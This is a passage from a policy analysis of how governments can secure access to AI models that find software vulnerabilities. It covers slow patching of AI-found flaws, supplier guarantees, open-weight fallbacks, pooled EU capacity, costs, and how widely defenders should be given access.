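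Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings from Project Glasswing. Its public ledger listed 7,349 of them, of which 5,276 were valid and distinct. Only 217 had a recorded fix.

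Maintainers had received reports of 5,083 valid flaws in the ledger and had fixed 217 of them, or 4.3 per cent. The fixes amount to only 0.6 per cent of all findings, partly because that total includes flaws nobody had reported to maintainers. The ledger may miss some fixes, as Anthropic said of its earlier count. Still, between September and November the company added 4,613 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes.

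Part of the delay comes from Anthropic. It said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws because it lacked people to check the rest. It has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, leaving them to do the checking.

That can work out badly for the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed low-severity flaws. This result is far worse than ENISA's 95 per cent, but curl is unusual because other tools had already found many of its flaws. When few real flaws remain, false alarms make up a larger share of a model's reports.

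In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft checked AI findings before maintainers saw them, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A national agency that scans open-source software could do the same, but it would have to pay for the reviewers.

The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argued in June that finding flaws without helping projects respond to them was likely to fail. The EU plans to provide some of this help through a pilot campaign, due by the end of 2026, that would use AI to speed up the patching of critical open-source software and pair maintainers with organisations willing to sponsor them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity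 challenges*.

Even a finished patch may take months to reach a government's systems. ENISA surveyed companies that manage other organisations' IT and found that 45 per cent had taken more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems (Help Net Security, *EU cyber scores look healthy*, 2026). For a ministry that uses such a company, a contract requiring faster patching may help more than a better model.

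An autumn 2026 attack on the European Commission showed that a body with access can still suffer a breach. The attacker used an AI tool and exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, a training website. The attack also stopped officials from entering salary information, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale*. Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, says the Commission detected the attack in October, while Antena 3 dates it to mid-November.

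For months before this, ENISA and CERT-EU had been using AI to search EU systems for flaws. The investigation was still open in late November, so it is too early to say whether they had missed a flaw, found one but not yet fixed it, or never examined that website. The attacker might also have used a stolen password, which a search for code errors would not prevent.

### The options and their costs

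Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that a government combine several ways of securing access or limiting the damage if it loses access. The dollar figures below come from their paper, and they describe those for hosting and evaluation as order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Option | Cost | What it protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantee | Little money, but possible political concessions | Sudden withdrawal by the supplier's government | That government breaks or suspends it |
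| Service that returns findings | Free for some open-source projects; staff to check reports | Having no access to the model itself | The provider stops, or the code is too sensitive to send |
| Open-weight model on national hardware | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of every foreign service | The model falls too far behind |
| Pooled regional capacity | A share of a larger programme | Costs too high for one state | Members disagree, or a shared supplier withdraws |
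| National evaluation team | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Reliance on developers' claims | It cannot get the newest models |
| Training a frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres | Dependence on foreign developers | Costs rise faster than the budget |

### Guarantees and second suppliers

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate standing assurances of access to models, like those they already seek for energy and defence supplies. The supplier's government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult before doing so, exempt allies and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. The June directive, after which foreign users lost access without warning, met none of these conditions.

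The supplier's government may want something in return for access. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with Washington. A country that controls something the United States needs has more bargaining power. The Netherlands, for instance, has ASML, the leading maker of the lithography machines used to produce advanced chips. Small states without such an asset would probably do better negotiating as a group.

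The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies will not rely on assurances alone. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski expect doubts about AI to be greater, because the models belong to private companies, which also have duties to shareholders and creditors.

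The comparison with satellite navigation is less encouraging for building a European equivalent of Mythos. A navigation satellite works for years after launch, but newer models overtook Mythos Preview within months, so a state that built its own model would have to keep replacing it.

Domestic rules cannot replace a guarantee either. France certifies cloud services under its SecNumCloud scheme, partly to stop a foreign government from switching them off. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cyber agency ANSSI, told Clubic that certification does not guarantee access to the underlying technology if a government blocks its export. He favours developing national or European alternatives but rejects complete self-sufficiency.

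By September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, though it did not yet have the newest Mythos. Both developers are American, so having a second supplier offers little protection against a change in US policy.

For this reason, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight fallback. In practice, those countries are the United States and China. Few European agencies would send sensitive code to a server in China, so for them a Chinese supplier is mainly useful for models they can run in their own countries.

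The US government follows similar advice. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national-security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

### Findings without the model

A government can sometimes benefit from a model's findings without using the model itself. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner uses Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities and sends the maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). A ministry that publishes its code, as some British government teams do, might be able to use such a service without getting approval to use the model. The model's developer would have less to fear, since the maintainer receives a report instead of a tool that could attack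 someone else.

Governments can also buy this work from companies. AISLE announced in September that it had audited the code of the EU's new platform for reporting vulnerabilities, which had gone live three days earlier. A public body can therefore get its code searched without waiting for a place in an access programme, though ideally an audit comes before a system goes live.

Such a service needs access to the code, which is the problem that made CERT-In cautious with Mythos. The provider also learns about every flaw before the government has fixed it, so a leak from the provider could be worse than a leak of the code alone. The government still depends on the provider's access to the model, and if the developer or the developer's government cuts that off, the service gets worse or stops.

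The United States is trying to coordinate findings nationally. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme meant to create a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and American critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* says CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department and private companies should take part. Industry announced at least five similar projects within two months, so maintainers may soon have to deal with several coordinating bodies.

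A clearinghouse could prevent a lot of wasted work. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said that the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Reports and enquiries to the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. But foreign governments would benefit from the American clearinghouse only if it shared warnings with them before attackers could study the patches.

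### Open-weight models as a hedge

An agency that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it whatever a foreign government decides. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights locally and buying enough hardware to run them, because a government can shut down a foreign hosting service as easily as it can block a closed model. They also advise agencies to practise switching from the closed model to the fallback. Defenders would then still have a tool after a withdrawal like the one in June, though a weaker one.

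Most governments can afford the hardware for one large model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip including the surrounding equipment. At that price, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip. They would draw roughly 100 kilowatts. Woodward and Rogoyski's higher estimate for national capacity makes sense if many agencies need to use the models at once and the system also needs secure buildings, a backup site and staff.

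The hedge loses value unless developers keep releasing newer weights. At AISI's faster doubling time, a model six months behind the frontier can complete tasks about 41 per cent as long as those a frontier model can. If no better open-weight model appeared for a year, the stored copy would be 18 months behind and the figure would fall to about 7 per cent. The copy would still find many ordinary flaws, but it would be a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do.

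New weights could stop arriving for political reasons. In July, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If Washington also pressed its allies to avoid them, it would have influence over both a country's main model and its fallback. China could also restrict future releases, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

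The reports prompted two public objections. The Little Tech Association wrote to American officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asking that safeguards depend on a model's capability, its users and how they deploy it, not on whether the developer has published the weights. Two days later Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Mozilla and others argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

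OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open-weight models, and OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to those models. Whether the security arguments are right does not depend on who makes them, but officials should be wary of either side's estimate of the danger.

The Little Tech letter also made a distinction, useful for government purchasing, between a service that a company operates from a rival state and a copy of the model's weights on a domestic machine. The service can receive the agency's data, and the rival state can order it shut off. If the domestic machine has no outside connection, the copy can't send data to the company or be shut off from abroad. The copy can still produce bad code or miss flaws, so the agency has to test it like any other supplier's product.

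Attackers can download the same open-weight models whether or not a government uses them. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* predicts that the narrowing gap will put advanced capabilities in the hands of more people, including malicious ones. Open-weight models give defenders roughly what an ordinary criminal can get, but a hostile state with its own frontier developer may have something better.

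### Pooling, testing and training

Small states can share equipment and specialists that none could afford alone. The Commission and ENISA plan a blueprint for secure access and a testing platform for organisations in energy, transport, health, finance and public administration, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*. ENISA and CERT-EU are also building a test platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. A hospital in a small member state could then get help from people who know how to run and check these models.

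Pooling does not make the EU independent. Its InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including funding for four or five data centres with about 100,000 processors each. But Europe imports the processors and pays about twice the American price for industrial electricity. Member states also have to agree on whose systems to examine first. Even with a joint platform, each state needs a few people of its own who can act on the findings.

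An evaluation team helps a government decide whether any of these options works. It can compare a restricted model with an open-weight one on the country's own software, a comparison not available from developers' announcements or foreign institutes' reports. It also gives the government something to offer developers in exchange for early access, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. A team costs tens of millions of dollars a year, but the largest difficulty for a small country may be hiring, because AI companies want the same people.

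Training a frontier model is out of reach for nearly every country. The cost of a final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. If a frontier run costs $1 billion in 2027, its equivalent in 2029 would cost more than $12 billion at that rate, or almost $6 billion at the slower rate of 2.4 times a year measured since 2016. A single frontier training cluster also needs 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

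Training a model to match last year's best costs far less than matching today's, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. But a government that wants a model of that level for cyber defence can usually download one. Training its own makes more sense where the market has neglected the country's language, or where officials cannot trust any foreign weights. Adapting an existing open-weight model for such a purpose costs less than $10 million. Woodward and Rogoyski think spending on basic security would almost certainly provide more protection today than spending on training.

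### Is the insurance worth buying?

The June withdrawal may have been an exception. Washington restored most access within weeks, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong reason to oppose another withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. They also point to the new American procedure for reviewing models before release, which makes continued government involvement likely.

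Another objection is that a country without access only has to wait, because open-weight models will spread whatever governments do, as strong encryption did in the 1990s despite American export controls. Restrictions on models may eventually fail too, but waiting for that could be dangerous. The encryption controls lasted until about 2000, and a country that waits even a few months for a cyber model may face attackers who already have one.

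Progress might also slow, which would make older models useful for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski considered it unwise to plan on a slowdown, and AISI's December results from Zero Energy have since made a plateau look less likely.

These objections are weak when applied to the cheaper precautions. Hardware for a stored open-weight model costs a few million dollars, and an agency can use the model every day on code it will not send abroad. Spending hundreds of millions on national computing capacity is harder to justify for cyber defence alone. Most governments could justify it only if hospitals, courts and other public services used the capacity too.

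### How many defenders should have access?

The companies that signed the July statement favour giving defenders broad access to powerful models. Wider access would let more organisations search private systems that nobody else can examine, but accounts could be stolen or misused.

A small risk adds up as more organisations get access. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. The yearly chance of at least one such case is 18 per cent with 20 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. The developer can close a stolen account, so the damage depends on how soon it notices. It could not recall stolen weights, which is a good reason to give agencies access through the developer's servers even when they would prefer to hold the model themselves.

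The benefit of giving another user access also depends on what that user will scan. Duplicates made up 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, so one more organisation searching popular open-source software may mostly add to maintainers' backlogs. A tax authority searching its own unpublished code would find flaws that nobody else is looking for. Access programmes could therefore prioritise organisations with important private systems and the staff to repair them, and serve open-source projects through scanners that return checked reports.

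A national cyber agency could hold the model access for government systems and use it to check them with each owner in turn, starting with systems that face the internet. According to CERT-EU, flaws in internet-facing software have been attackers' most damaging way into EU bodies for two years running. Giving access to one well-guarded agency adds less risk than giving separate accounts to 50 ministries, though the agency may become a bottleneck if it has too few staff.

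Woodward and Rogoyski propose that developers keep serving national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams in allied states even when they cut off everyone else. This would have helped in June, when Anthropic switched its models off for everyone. Developers would need to verify these users in advance and keep their accounts separate, and the US government would have to agree to the exemption.

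Restricting access to the most capable models makes most sense while attackers have nothing comparable. In July, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models to reach a similar level between April and July 2027. As that time approaches, keeping a model from a hospital or a small country's cyber agency will hinder attackers less and defenders more. Developers could widen access in steps as open-weight models catch up, giving new users time to fix the flaws they find before criminals can search for them.
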